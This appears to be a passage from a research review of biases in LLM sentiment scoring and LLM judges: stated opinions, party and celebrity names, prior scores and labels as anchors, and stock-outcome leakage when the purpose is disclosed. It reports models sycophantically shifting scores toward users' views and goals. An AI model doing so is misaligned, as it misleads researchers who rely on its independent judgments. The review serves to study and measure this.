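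Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the movement brought the models' estimates closer to or further from what Bayes' rule implies, given each model's own probabilities. Sycophancy generally increased the error where a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it where the model had underreacted. The reduction is a coincidence, so a falling error rate doesn't prove that a model is free of sycophancy.

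A researcher measuring sentiment wants the model's reading of the text alone. If the researcher mentions in the prompt that they expect complaints, and the model reasonably gives that expectation some weight, the scores will partly repeat the expectation while appearing to confirm it. The whole shift in scores is therefore framing bias in this setting, whether it comes from sycophancy or from reasonable updating. The cause still matters for the remedy, because removing sycophancy would not stop a model from treating a stated opinion as evidence.

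None of these three studies scored sentiment. A user's opinion could matter less in sentiment scoring, since the model has the whole text to read and doesn't need the user to supply a missing fact. But it could also matter more, since there is often no single right answer. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine open-weight models on subjective material, including 3,777 statements that rest on unsupported assumptions. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often made the models more likely to agree with or validate the user. An instruction to judge independently tended to make them less likely to do so.

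To measure how a stated opinion affects sentiment scores, a researcher could have the model score the same reviews twice, once with "I think this review is negative" added to the prompt and once with "I think this review is positive". This is better than comparing either version with a plain prompt, because the two added sentences are equally long and equally personal and differ only in polarity.

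Users can also reveal an opinion without stating it. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models for their positions on contentious political topics and changed only the vocabulary of the question, for instance from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". The models' positions moved toward the side associated with the words by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The new wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The study measured the models' own positions, not their ratings of texts, but a researcher who asks for the tone of posts about "illegal immigrants" also hints at an opinion.

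### Party names

A party name in the prompt can suggest an answer without stating it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested this in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, on a task close to sentiment scoring. They used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer had removed the party names from these statements for a 2018 study of human coders. One statement is "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Adding a party changes "We" to "We Greens" or "We Social Democrats".

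Vallejo Vera and Driggers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B label each statement under five conditions: with no party named, and with each of four parties from left to right. The labels (positive, negative, and neutral or unclear) described the statement's stance on immigration, which is not quite the same as its tone. They ran every prompt ten times at temperature zero and kept the most frequent label. The shares below are calculated from the coefficients of their regression model.

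| Party in the statement | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 25.7% | 32.5% |
| Greens (left) | 55.7% | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 48.5% | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 39.7% | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 25.9% | 24.3% | 49.8% |

Naming the Greens raised the share of statements labeled positive by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the Freedom Party raised the share labeled negative by 17.2 points. The models labeled 56% of the same 200 statements positive when they were presented as Green policy, and 26% when they were presented as Freedom Party policy. Noise between runs probably doesn't explain the difference, since the models mostly gave similar labels when rerun.

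Human coders had shown similar biases, but only for the Greens and the Freedom Party. The Social Democrats' name shifted the models' labels but had no detectable effect on people's. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that the effects are larger in models. Under the same statistical specification, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 points for people and 45.6 points for models. The 45.6 figure is larger than the 13.9 figure because it applies to a single statement of average content, while 13.9 is an average over the whole set, including statements too clear for a party name to change their labels.

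GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also depended on the party named. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's. A researcher who validated GPT-4o on centre-left texts would have greatly overestimated its agreement with human coders on far-right texts.

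### Politicians, companies and famous backers

Names inside the text can also act as source cues. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences. Seven models scored the sentiment toward the named politician in six languages. The scores were biased in favour of left-wing politicians and against far-right ones, even though the sentences were otherwise identical. The larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Seo and colleagues found the opposite for wrong opinions, which larger models resisted better. One possible reason is that larger models have learned more about the politicians, which helps on a factual question but adds associations with the name that can bias a sentiment score.

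*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test that uses paired prompts. The model rates the sentiment of a sentence about financial performance from 1 (bad) to 5 (good) twice, once with the company named in the prompt and once without. The average difference between the two scores shows how far, and in which direction, naming that company shifts the score. Comparing these shifts shows whether the model favors some companies over others.

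In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They added "Peter Thiel backs this model", "Elon Musk backs this model" or the same sentence with the name of Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors. Either famous name moved the probability of the choice by about 13 points compared with Kazemi's.

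The 13 points come from a forced choice between two options, not from a rating. The experiment also used only one pair of business models, with 20 runs for each name. Repeated runs were necessary because GPT-4o's probability for one option ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 when Camuffo and colleagues sent it the same prompt 100 times. But the repeated runs only show that the names mattered for this pair, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for other businesses.

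### Nationality and language

Camuffo and colleagues found far larger effects when they assigned the model a role. Its choice between the same two business models differed by 16 points between an investor's and a founder's viewpoint, and by 85 points between a founder's and an environmental activist's. Some difference is expected, since a role is an instruction to judge from a particular position. Its size is surprising because the question was which business would succeed, not which one the activist would like.

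Filip and colleagues compared their citizen roles with a subtler cue, which was to present the statements about Russia and Ukraine in Russian or Ukrainian. They expected either cue to raise scores for the matching country and lower them for its opponent. The language made little difference, while the citizen roles shifted scores much more, mostly in favour of the citizen's own country.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro followed the expected pattern fairly well, and their scores shifted little on average. Scores from the two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, shifted more. They generally rose for negative statements and fell for positive ones, whichever language or citizenship the prompt specified. In one odd exception to the pattern of favouring one's own side, Russian citizenship raised the open models' scores for statements negative about Ukraine more than Ukrainian citizenship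 did.

The open models' scores had moved toward the middle of the scale. On a balanced set of statements, lower scores for positive statements and higher scores for negative ones can cancel out, leaving a directional shift near zero even though the model distinguishes less sharply between good and bad news. Filip and colleagues saw the change because they calculated the shift separately for positive and negative statements, as anyone testing a source cue should.

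### When a source cue is legitimate context

A party name can help a reader understand a vague statement. "A modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something more welcoming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers measured shifts that match the parties' known positions, and they describe the models as using prior knowledge to put the statements in context, much as people do. As with the citizen roles, whether this is a bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. The name is relevant to what the party intends, but not to how the statement itself describes immigration. Human coders also respond to the name, but they may share the bias.

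Context should matter most for statements with more than one plausible reading. If a manifesto plainly calls for fewer immigrants, adding a party name should not turn the label positive. As a partial check, a researcher could ask people to pick out the unambiguous statements without seeing the parties, then measure the shift on those alone. A shift on these statements would be hard to defend as interpretation.

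Useful context can still bias a comparison. Suppose a political scientist scores manifestos with the party names visible and then uses the scores to show that the Greens are friendlier to immigration than the Freedom Party. Some of the difference will come from the manifestos, and some from what the model already associates with the two parties. The researcher can't separate the two from the scores alone, and so should remove the names for this comparison, even if they make individual labels more accurate.

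Camuffo and colleagues asked which business was more likely to succeed, and a rich, well-connected investor plausibly improves a company's chances. They call the effect of famous backers contamination by irrelevant prestige, but the backers may be relevant to that question. The same shift would be plainly wrong if the question were which plan was better written. It would also be wrong in sentiment scoring, because a celebrity's support doesn't change the tone of a product description.

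### Earlier scores

Scoring systems often judge a text more than once. A first model may label every review and a second may check the labels, or a writer may revise a text until it scores high enough. If the earlier score stays in the prompt, it can act as an anchor, pulling the new judgement toward it. The term comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

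Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on eight LLM judges. The task was grading the quality of answers from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. They used 20 fixed texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote all the texts with instructions to be competent but not exceptional. Each judge graded every text under three conditions:

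- **C0** contained the task, the answer and the grading criteria.
- **C1** added that the answer was a revision.
- **C2** added that it was a revision, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality and always counted as a fail. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 calls for every combination of judge, text and condition at each of four temperature settings. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table shows the change from C0 to C2.

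| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
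| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of texts is likely to explain. The effect on pass/fail decisions was sometimes large. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate on the same answers fell by 22 percentage points when the prompt included a meaningless failing score, though the interval around this estimate is wide because the effect varied between texts. On average across the judges, scores fell by only 0.047 points for code reviews but by 0.338 points for factual answers.

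Kapetanovic and colleagues made hundreds of thousands of calls on only 20 texts. Repeating a call on the same text reveals nothing about other texts, so they computed their intervals by resampling the texts rather than the calls. The results all concern quality grading, and the newest judges in the table are at least a year old, so the results don't establish whether an earlier sentiment score would influence current models as strongly.

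The judges weren't told that the prior scores were random. A real score from an earlier grader would carry some information, and Kapetanovic and colleagues mention evidence that seeing prior scores can help human raters whose ratings are noisy. Giving the score some weight may be reasonable, as with a user's opinion, but it defeats the purpose of asking for a second, independent judgement.

### Does the value of the earlier score matter?

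Kapetanovic and colleagues found a threshold-like pattern when GPT-4.1 scored one creative-writing text, in which the presence of a prior score in the prompt shifted the model's score and the value of that prior score added little. They examined the probabilities the model gave to each digit of its score. Without any metadata, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With a prior score in the prompt, "4" rose to 1.000 and "5" fell to 0.000, after rounding. The results were almost the same for prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, although a 1.0 should lower the score more than a 3.9 if the model were adjusting toward the prior score.

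The mean score for this text fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and to 4.36 when it also gave the attempt number and prior score. So nearly a third of the total drop came from mentioning the revision. The rest can't be attributed to the prior score alone, because the attempt number was added at the same time. Separating their effects would require a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend for future work.

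Even GPT-4.1 didn't always show the threshold pattern. On a summarisation text that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test remedies, each additional point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points. At that rate, a prior score of 1.0 would give a new score about 0.8 points lower than a prior score of 3.9 would. Among the Llama models, only the smallest showed any sign of the pattern, and that sign was weak.

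Because every prior score was a fail, the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would pull judgements up. Some of the drop could also be a penalty for having failed before rather than anchoring. The summarisation text is evidence for anchoring, since a penalty for failing wouldn't depend on the size of the failing score. An earlier sentiment label can be positive or negative, so a researcher would have to test both directions. Temkit's experiments suggest that both can matter, since judgements followed the polarity of the verdicts that filled the conversation.

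Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, studied anchoring on numerical estimates. In 60 of their questions, the model first decided whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated the quantity. They measured the pull with an index from psychology:

$$\text{A-Index} = \left|\frac{\text{median answer after high anchor} - \text{median answer after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}\right|$$

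An index of 0 means that the anchor's value made no difference, and 1 means that the answers moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6, while GPT-4o averaged 0.34 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.28. The slope of 0.27 for GPT-4.1's summarisation scores measures roughly the same thing, so the anchor's effect on those scores was similar in size. On the creative-writing text, the index for the leading digit would be close to zero.

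Another 40 questions came after an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result. Across both kinds of question, between 22% and 61% showed a clear anchoring effect, depending on the model. Irrelevant numbers generally had less influence on the more capable models.

Huang and colleagues used causal tracing to find where anchoring arises in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model normally, ran it again with part of its input corrupted, and then restored the original internal activations at one token and one layer at a time. If a restoration brings back the original answer, that token and layer matter to the effect. The anchor's tokens mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network, where a model is still combining neighbouring words into units of meaning, so Huang and colleagues describe anchoring as shallow.

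The causal tracing result doesn't conflict with the sudden jump in GPT-4.1's digit probabilities, because tracing locates an influence inside the network, while the digit probabilities show only its final result. It doesn't explain the jump either, since the tracing covered ten estimation questions in a different model. Llama 3.1 8B's results are a reason for caution about combining the studies, because it showed clear anchoring on 35% of Huang and colleagues' questions, yet its scores as a judge barely changed. An anchor may have less influence when a model grades a text than when it has to guess a number, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same texts and its scores shifted by 0.7 points.

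### Labels as anchors

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, which are closer to how most people record sentiment. Their employer, the messaging company Infobip, has a system that checks whether advertising messages follow the rules. Human reviewers had sorted 441 messages into compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 222 wrong and 219 right.

GPT-4.1 judged the 222 messages the classifier had mislabelled, both with and without the wrong label in the prompt. It found the correct answer for 21.6% of them without the label and 11.3% with it. Showing a checker the existing label can therefore roughly halve the number of errors it corrects.

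Kapetanovic and colleagues put a made-up, wrong earlier label in the prompt for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had judged 167 of the messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the made-up label on 17 of these (10.18%). The number of messages on which it agreed with the made-up label rose from 25 to 41. Random changes would not favour that label so strongly, although a few of the 17 judgments might have changed in a second run anyway.

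Anchors can also arise within a single answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier research in which a model rated several attributes of the same thing, and the first ratings influenced the later ones. If a prompt asks for a hotel review's sentiment toward the room, the food and the staff, in that order, the staff score may therefore differ from the score the model would give if asked about the staff alone. Example labels in a prompt can have a related effect, even though they belong to other texts.

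### Do warnings and step-by-step reasoning help?

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies separately on GPT-4.1 with the summarisation text. One was a warning to ignore the earlier score, which ended "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." The other was an instruction to analyse each grading criterion step by step before scoring.

| Prompt | Mean score without metadata | Mean score with prior score | Shift |
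|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither reduced the shift, and reasoning increased it by about half. The warning raised the anchored score from 3.82 to 4.04, which is above the pass mark. But it raised the score slightly more when the prompt contained no anchor, so the gap between the anchored and unanchored scores remained. The warning could easily have looked successful without a comparison to a warned prompt that contained no anchor.

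The warning reduced the slope from 0.27 to about zero, so it no longer mattered whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The judge still gave a lower score when any prior score was present. Step-by-step reasoning raised the slope from 0.27 to 0.51. The written analysis may have given the judge more opportunity to find faults that fit the earlier score, but the experiment didn't examine the reasoning.

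On the compliance messages, the warning worked much better. This table covers the 219 messages with made-up wrong labels.

| Prompt | Accuracy without a label | Accuracy with a wrong label | Correct judgements that changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 (10.2%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 (13.4%) |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 (4.3%) |

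With the warning, the wrong label caused no net loss of accuracy, though the true change could be up to about five points in either direction. Seven correct judgements still switched to the label in the prompt. Reasoning lowered accuracy by eight points when the prompt had no label, and its effect on the anchoring was too uncertain to determine. The warning was less effective on the messages that the classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them with the warning alone and 22.5% with both the warning and the label, so the label still prevented about a quarter of the corrections.

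The evidence is too limited to conclude that warnings work for labels and fail for numbers. The numerical test used one text, both tests used one model, and the tasks differed in more than the form of the answer.

Huang and colleagues' results on estimation are similarly mixed. Asking Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to think carefully slightly increased the share of anchored questions. A more elaborate procedure, in which the model first set a standard for its answer and then reconsidered, reduced the share from 35% to 25% for Llama but had no effect on Qwen. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had the lowest shares, at 25% and 22%. That training may help more than a request to reason, but it doesn't eliminate anchoring. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the eight judges, and an earlier score still lowered its grades by 0.27 points.

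## Telling the model what the score is for

A prompt can bias sentiment scores by disclosing what they are for, even if it contains no opinion, party name or earlier score. Finance researchers often have a model score company documents and then check whether the scores predict share prices. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, tests whether mentioning this purpose in the prompt biases the scores.

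The study used transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls from January 2022 to December 2024. The S&P 500 is an index of large American firms, and on earnings calls a company's managers present the latest results and answer analysts' questions. GPT-4o mini scored each company's "business sentiment" for a given month from −1 to 1. The goal-blind prompt mentioned no purpose. The only change in the goal-aware condition was an added sentence saying that the score would later be used in a regression to predict the company's stock return for that month.

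### The portfolio test

Cao and colleagues judged the scores by how useful they would have been for picking stocks. Each month they ranked the companies by score, bought the top fifth and sold the bottom fifth short. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. The spread is the top fifth's return minus the bottom fifth's. With a spread of 1.5%, buying $100 of the top fifth and shorting $100 of the bottom fifth would have earned $1.50 in a month, ignoring trading costs. If the scores were unrelated to returns, the spread would average about zero.

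The table shows average monthly returns before and after the model's knowledge cutoff (October 1, 2023), the date its training data ends.

| Period and prompt | Top fifth | Bottom fifth | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, goal-aware | 0.661% | −0.891% | 1.552% |
| Before the cutoff, goal-blind | 0.095% | −0.974% | 1.069% |
| After the cutoff, goal-aware | 2.788% | 0.518% | 2.269% |
| After the cutoff, goal-blind | 2.848% | 0.609% | 2.239% |

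Before the cutoff, the added sentence raised the spread by 0.483 percentage points a month, or 45%. After the cutoff, it raised the spread by 0.030 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The increase before the cutoff is statistically significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that disclosing the purpose can't lower the spread.

All of the gain came from the top fifth. With the goal-aware prompt, the top fifth was a better group of companies to buy because it had either more future winners or fewer future losers. The bottom fifth was a slightly worse group to short.

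### Why the cutoff works as a check

The higher spread before the cutoff has two possible explanations. Stating the purpose may have helped the model pick up remarks in the calls that matter to investors. Or the model may have used information about the share price from its training data, which probably included articles written after the calls that reported what happened to the companies.

The advantage disappeared for calls after the training cutoff, which is good evidence that the added sentence let remembered outcomes leak into the scores. If the sentence had instead made the model read more perceptively, it should have helped as much with calls from 2024 as with calls from 2022. The model can't remember outcomes from 2024 because its training data contains nothing about that year, so those calls work like a held-out set.

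Language models memorize market outcomes, and their accuracy can drop abruptly for dates after the training period. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which GPT-4o recalled the S&P 500's closing level to within 1% for dates in its training period but made far larger errors for later dates.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this memory for individual companies. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Since the prompt contained no news, a confident answer had to come from training. Their measure of recall is the probability of the two definite answers:

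$$\text{recall} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, ticker and that date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Across all companies and dates in the training period, recall was at least 0.95 in 23% of cases, but it never exceeded 0.0001 in 2024, just after the model's cutoff.

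Gao and colleagues then had the model rate whether news headlines were good, neutral or bad for the share price. Within the training period, a headline rated one step better went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This link was about a third stronger when recall was one standard deviation higher, but recall didn't strengthen it in 2024. So recalled outcomes can influence how the model rates news. However, the prompt always mentioned the share price, so the experiment doesn't show whether this influence depends on telling the model what the score is for.

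### How informative were the changes in score?

Cao and colleagues also ran a regression across companies for each month and averaged the results. They first converted the scores to percentiles, so that each score showed where a company ranked among the others that month. In simplified form, the regression is

$$\text{return} = a + b \cdot \text{blind} + c \cdot (\text{aware} - \text{blind}) + \text{controls}$$

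where "blind" and "aware" are a company's percentiles under the two prompts. The coefficient $c$ shows whether the companies that moved up because of the added sentence went on to earn higher returns. If $c$ equals $b$, a move of ten percentiles caused by the sentence predicts returns as well as a ten-percentile difference in the original scores. If $c$ is zero, the moves reveal nothing about returns.

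Before the cutoff, $b$ was 1.279 and $c$ was 0.682, so the moves were about half as informative as the original scores. After the cutoff, $b$ was almost unchanged at 1.273 and $c$ was zero to three decimal places. The difference between the two values of $c$ is barely significant ($p = 0.046$).

The experiment covers only 21 months before the cutoff and 15 after it, so the 95% interval for the earlier value of $c$ is wide, from about 0.06 to 1.3. This is reasonable evidence that some leakage occurred, but it gives only a very rough idea of how much.

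The same pattern appeared in a task other than sentiment scoring. GPT-4o mini scored how much competition a company faced, and the sentence added to the prompt mentioned predicting earnings. Before the cutoff, companies whose competition scores rose under the goal-aware prompt tended to report lower earnings ($c = -0.188$). After the cutoff, there was no clear relationship.

### Hints, self-audits and a second model

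Cao and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with three variations. In each row of the table, $c$ describes how the scores moved relative to the goal-blind scores.

| Variation | $c$ before the cutoff | $c$ after the cutoff | $p$-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 0.682 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Purpose hinted at in an earlier exchange | 0.709 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Purpose stated, with a self-audit | 0.373 | −0.015 | 0.157 |
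| Purpose stated, Gemini 2.5 | 0.849 | −0.016 | 0.047 |

For the hint, the researchers placed a short conversation before the goal-blind prompt. The user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns, and the model replied that they do, but only modestly and for a short time. Nothing connected this exchange to the scoring task, yet the resulting changes in scores were as informative about returns as those caused by stating the purpose. Someone who discusses a research idea with a chatbot and then asks for scores in the same conversation could easily do the same by accident.

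Cao and colleagues conclude that the hint had nearly as much influence as the explicit statement. The coefficients don't quite establish this, because $c$ measures how informative each percentile of movement was, not how far the scores moved. A hint that moved the scores half as far as the statement did could still have the same coefficient.

The self-audit was an instruction added to the goal-aware prompt. It told the model to choose the score that best predicts returns, look for any reliance on knowledge of the stock's actual performance, and give a final score that penalised such reliance. The coefficient fell by about 45%, from 0.682 to 0.373. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a partial remedy.

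The evidence for even a partial effect is weak. The reduction of 0.309 is about as large as the standard error of the original estimate (0.299), so it could be due to chance. The remaining 0.373 is significant only at the 10% level, and it doesn't differ significantly from the value after the cutoff. The instruction was also an odd test of self-restraint, since its first step told the model to aim for returns. And if GPT-4o mini returned only a number, as in the main experiment, it couldn't write out the audit.

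Other research gives stronger reason to doubt that instructions can suppress memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models had an unfair advantage on questions whose answers were probably in their training data, and the instruction removed only 48% of it. The study tested forecasting rather than sentiment scoring, but the problem of ignoring a known outcome is the same.

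The wording of such an instruction matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to act as if its knowledge ended before certain historical events, and asked whether those events had happened. It complied 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction, and 89.5% of the time when it first restated its cutoff in a short sentence and then recalled relevant facts with their dates. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable. On questions about the consequences of later events, it reduced GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up facts the model was supposed to ignore. A long self-audit might have the same effect.

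The Gemini results closely match the original ones, so a quirk of GPT-4o mini is an unlikely explanation. But Gemini 2.5's cutoff is January 2025, and the sample Cao and colleagues describe ends in December 2024. Their Gemini data must extend further, and they don't say how far, so it is hard to know how much to trust the post-cutoff result.

### First Republic Bank

Cao and colleagues also gave both prompts to GPT-5, which writes out its reasoning before answering. One transcript was from First Republic Bank's earnings call on April 24, 2023. Customers had been withdrawing deposits since Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March, and a group of large banks had provided $30 billion to help. The model had to score sentiment for the month ending April 28, three days before regulators seized First Republic on May 1.

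Under the goal-blind prompt, GPT-5 noted the lost deposits and planned layoffs, but also that the bank had kept 97% of its client relationships and that its liquidity was more than twice its uninsured deposits. It called the tone cautiously optimistic and scored it 0.3. Under the goal-aware prompt, it gave more weight to the emergency borrowing, the suspended dividend and the layoffs. It wrote that sentiment was probably very low "leading up to their failure on May 1, 2023", and gave a score of −0.55.

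No one listening to the call could have known about the seizure a week later, so this is clearly leakage. But leakage may not explain the whole gap of 0.85. An estimate between −0.38 and −0.5 appears in the goal-aware reasoning before any mention of the failure, and it is based on problems in the transcript. Memory may have influenced that estimate too, but a harsher reading of the same facts could also have produced it.

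The reasoning the model wrote without being told the goal also doesn't prove that its score was free of hindsight. Li and colleagues told models trained for reasoning to ignore later events, and 98.8% of the written reasoning did not mention those events. Leaked knowledge still improved these models' forecasts more than it improved those of models without such training.

The First Republic example illustrates what leakage can look like but isn't evidence of how often it happens. Its timing doesn't match the main experiment, which used the latest call available before the month began. The example is vivid because the company was heading for collapse, but GPT-4o mini's higher spread came from better selections for the top fifth.

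### Does the model trade accuracy for prediction?

Cao and colleagues explain their results as a change in what the model optimizes for. Under the goal-blind prompt, it gives its best estimate of sentiment, while under the goal-aware prompt it trades some of that accuracy for a stronger correlation with stock returns. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which rewards answers that serve the user's stated purpose, and compare it to sycophancy.

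They describe the trade-off in words, but a simple formula makes it easier to test. Let $s$ be the score, $\theta$ the true sentiment, $y$ the later return and $I$ everything the model can use, including its memory. Suppose the model minimises

$$E[(s-\theta)^2] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,y)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on predicting returns. The best score is then

$$s = E[\theta \mid I] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(E[y \mid I] - E[y]\big)$$

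The first term is the model's estimate of sentiment. The second raises a company's score when the model predicts an above-average return and lowers it when the model predicts a below-average one. The model has memorized some returns from before the cutoff, so for that period the second term moves scores toward the actual outcomes, as Cao and colleagues found.

The second term averages zero because expected returns above and below the average cancel out. If this account is right, the added sentence biases the scores of individual companies without shifting the average score. The experiment can't confirm this, because it only ranks companies against each other within each month. If the sentence had also lowered every score by 0.2, the results would have been the same. The study is therefore evidence that scores move toward known outcomes, but not that disclosing a purpose makes them more positive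 or negative overall.

Other stated purposes may shift scores in a consistent direction. For example, *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges mostly became more lenient about unsafe responses when told what their verdicts would lead to, although there was no outcome to remember.

Under this account, some of the goal-aware advantage should also have survived after the cutoff, because a model that was really trying to predict returns would still use clues in the call itself, such as a hint about next quarter's orders. The estimated advantage after the cutoff was zero, but the calls may contain few clues beyond their tone, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small advantage. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that mentioning stock returns and repeating the date just made the model more likely to recall what happened to that stock.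 A prompt that mentioned returns without making them the purpose would help separate the two explanations. The hint in the earlier conversation came close to this, and it worked as well as the stated purpose.

The role of human feedback is untested. Comparing a model before and after that stage of training would test it directly.

### Could the market have changed instead?

The cutoff test assumes that nothing else relevant changed in October 2023. However, the goal-blind spread more than doubled after that date, from 1.069% to 2.239%, even though nothing in the prompt directed the model toward returns. Part of the increase may reflect the market as a whole, since $b$ stayed the same in regressions that control for each stock's sensitivity to the market.

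Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had this problem with the same model, also using sentiment scores from earnings calls. Leakage should make scores predict returns better before the cutoff than after it. They found a significantly weaker link before the cutoff, which neither leakage nor its absence can explain. They concluded that the relationship between sentiment and returns had probably changed, and that the test was uninformative for returns.

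Cao and colleagues' comparison is safer, because it used both prompts on the same companies in the same months, so any general change in the market would affect both. It would still mislead if the goal-aware prompt emphasised things that investors cared about in 2022 but not in 2024. Comparing Gemini with GPT-4o mini from October 2023 to December 2024 could settle this, because only Gemini's training data could include outcomes from those 15 months. If the advantage of stating the purpose comes from training data, only Gemini should show it in that period. Cao and colleagues don't report those months separately. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison with forecasting questions from late 2024. A DeepSeek model whose training data covered that period had clearly smaller errors than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers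 could not have been in either model's training data.

Goal-blind prompts seem to cause little leakage of this kind. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models score 1,946 earnings calls from 2024. Their prompt gave no purpose and told the models to rely only on the text. Two of the models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, had cutoffs in the middle of that year. If these models had been drawing on memorized share prices, their sentiment scores would have become less correlated with the market's reaction after their cutoffs. But DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.27, and the correlations also rose for the models whose cutoffs fell outside the year.

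### Hiding the company's name

A model can't easily remember what happened to a company it doesn't recognise. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, therefore replaced company names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each headline was good or bad for the share price. Hiding the names increased trading profits on headlines from the training period, especially for large companies. The researchers had expected profits to fall because the model would lose the benefit of hindsight.

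Their explanation is a distraction effect, in which a model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the text. A headline announcing that Google will report its earnings tomorrow is neutral, but a model that associates Google with success may call it good news. Memory seems to have made GPT-3.5's scores worse at predicting returns, while it made GPT-4o mini's goal-aware scores better. These findings are compatible because the first involves general impressions of a company and the second involves memory of specific outcomes. Both kinds of memory introduce errors if the score is supposed to measure the tone of the text.

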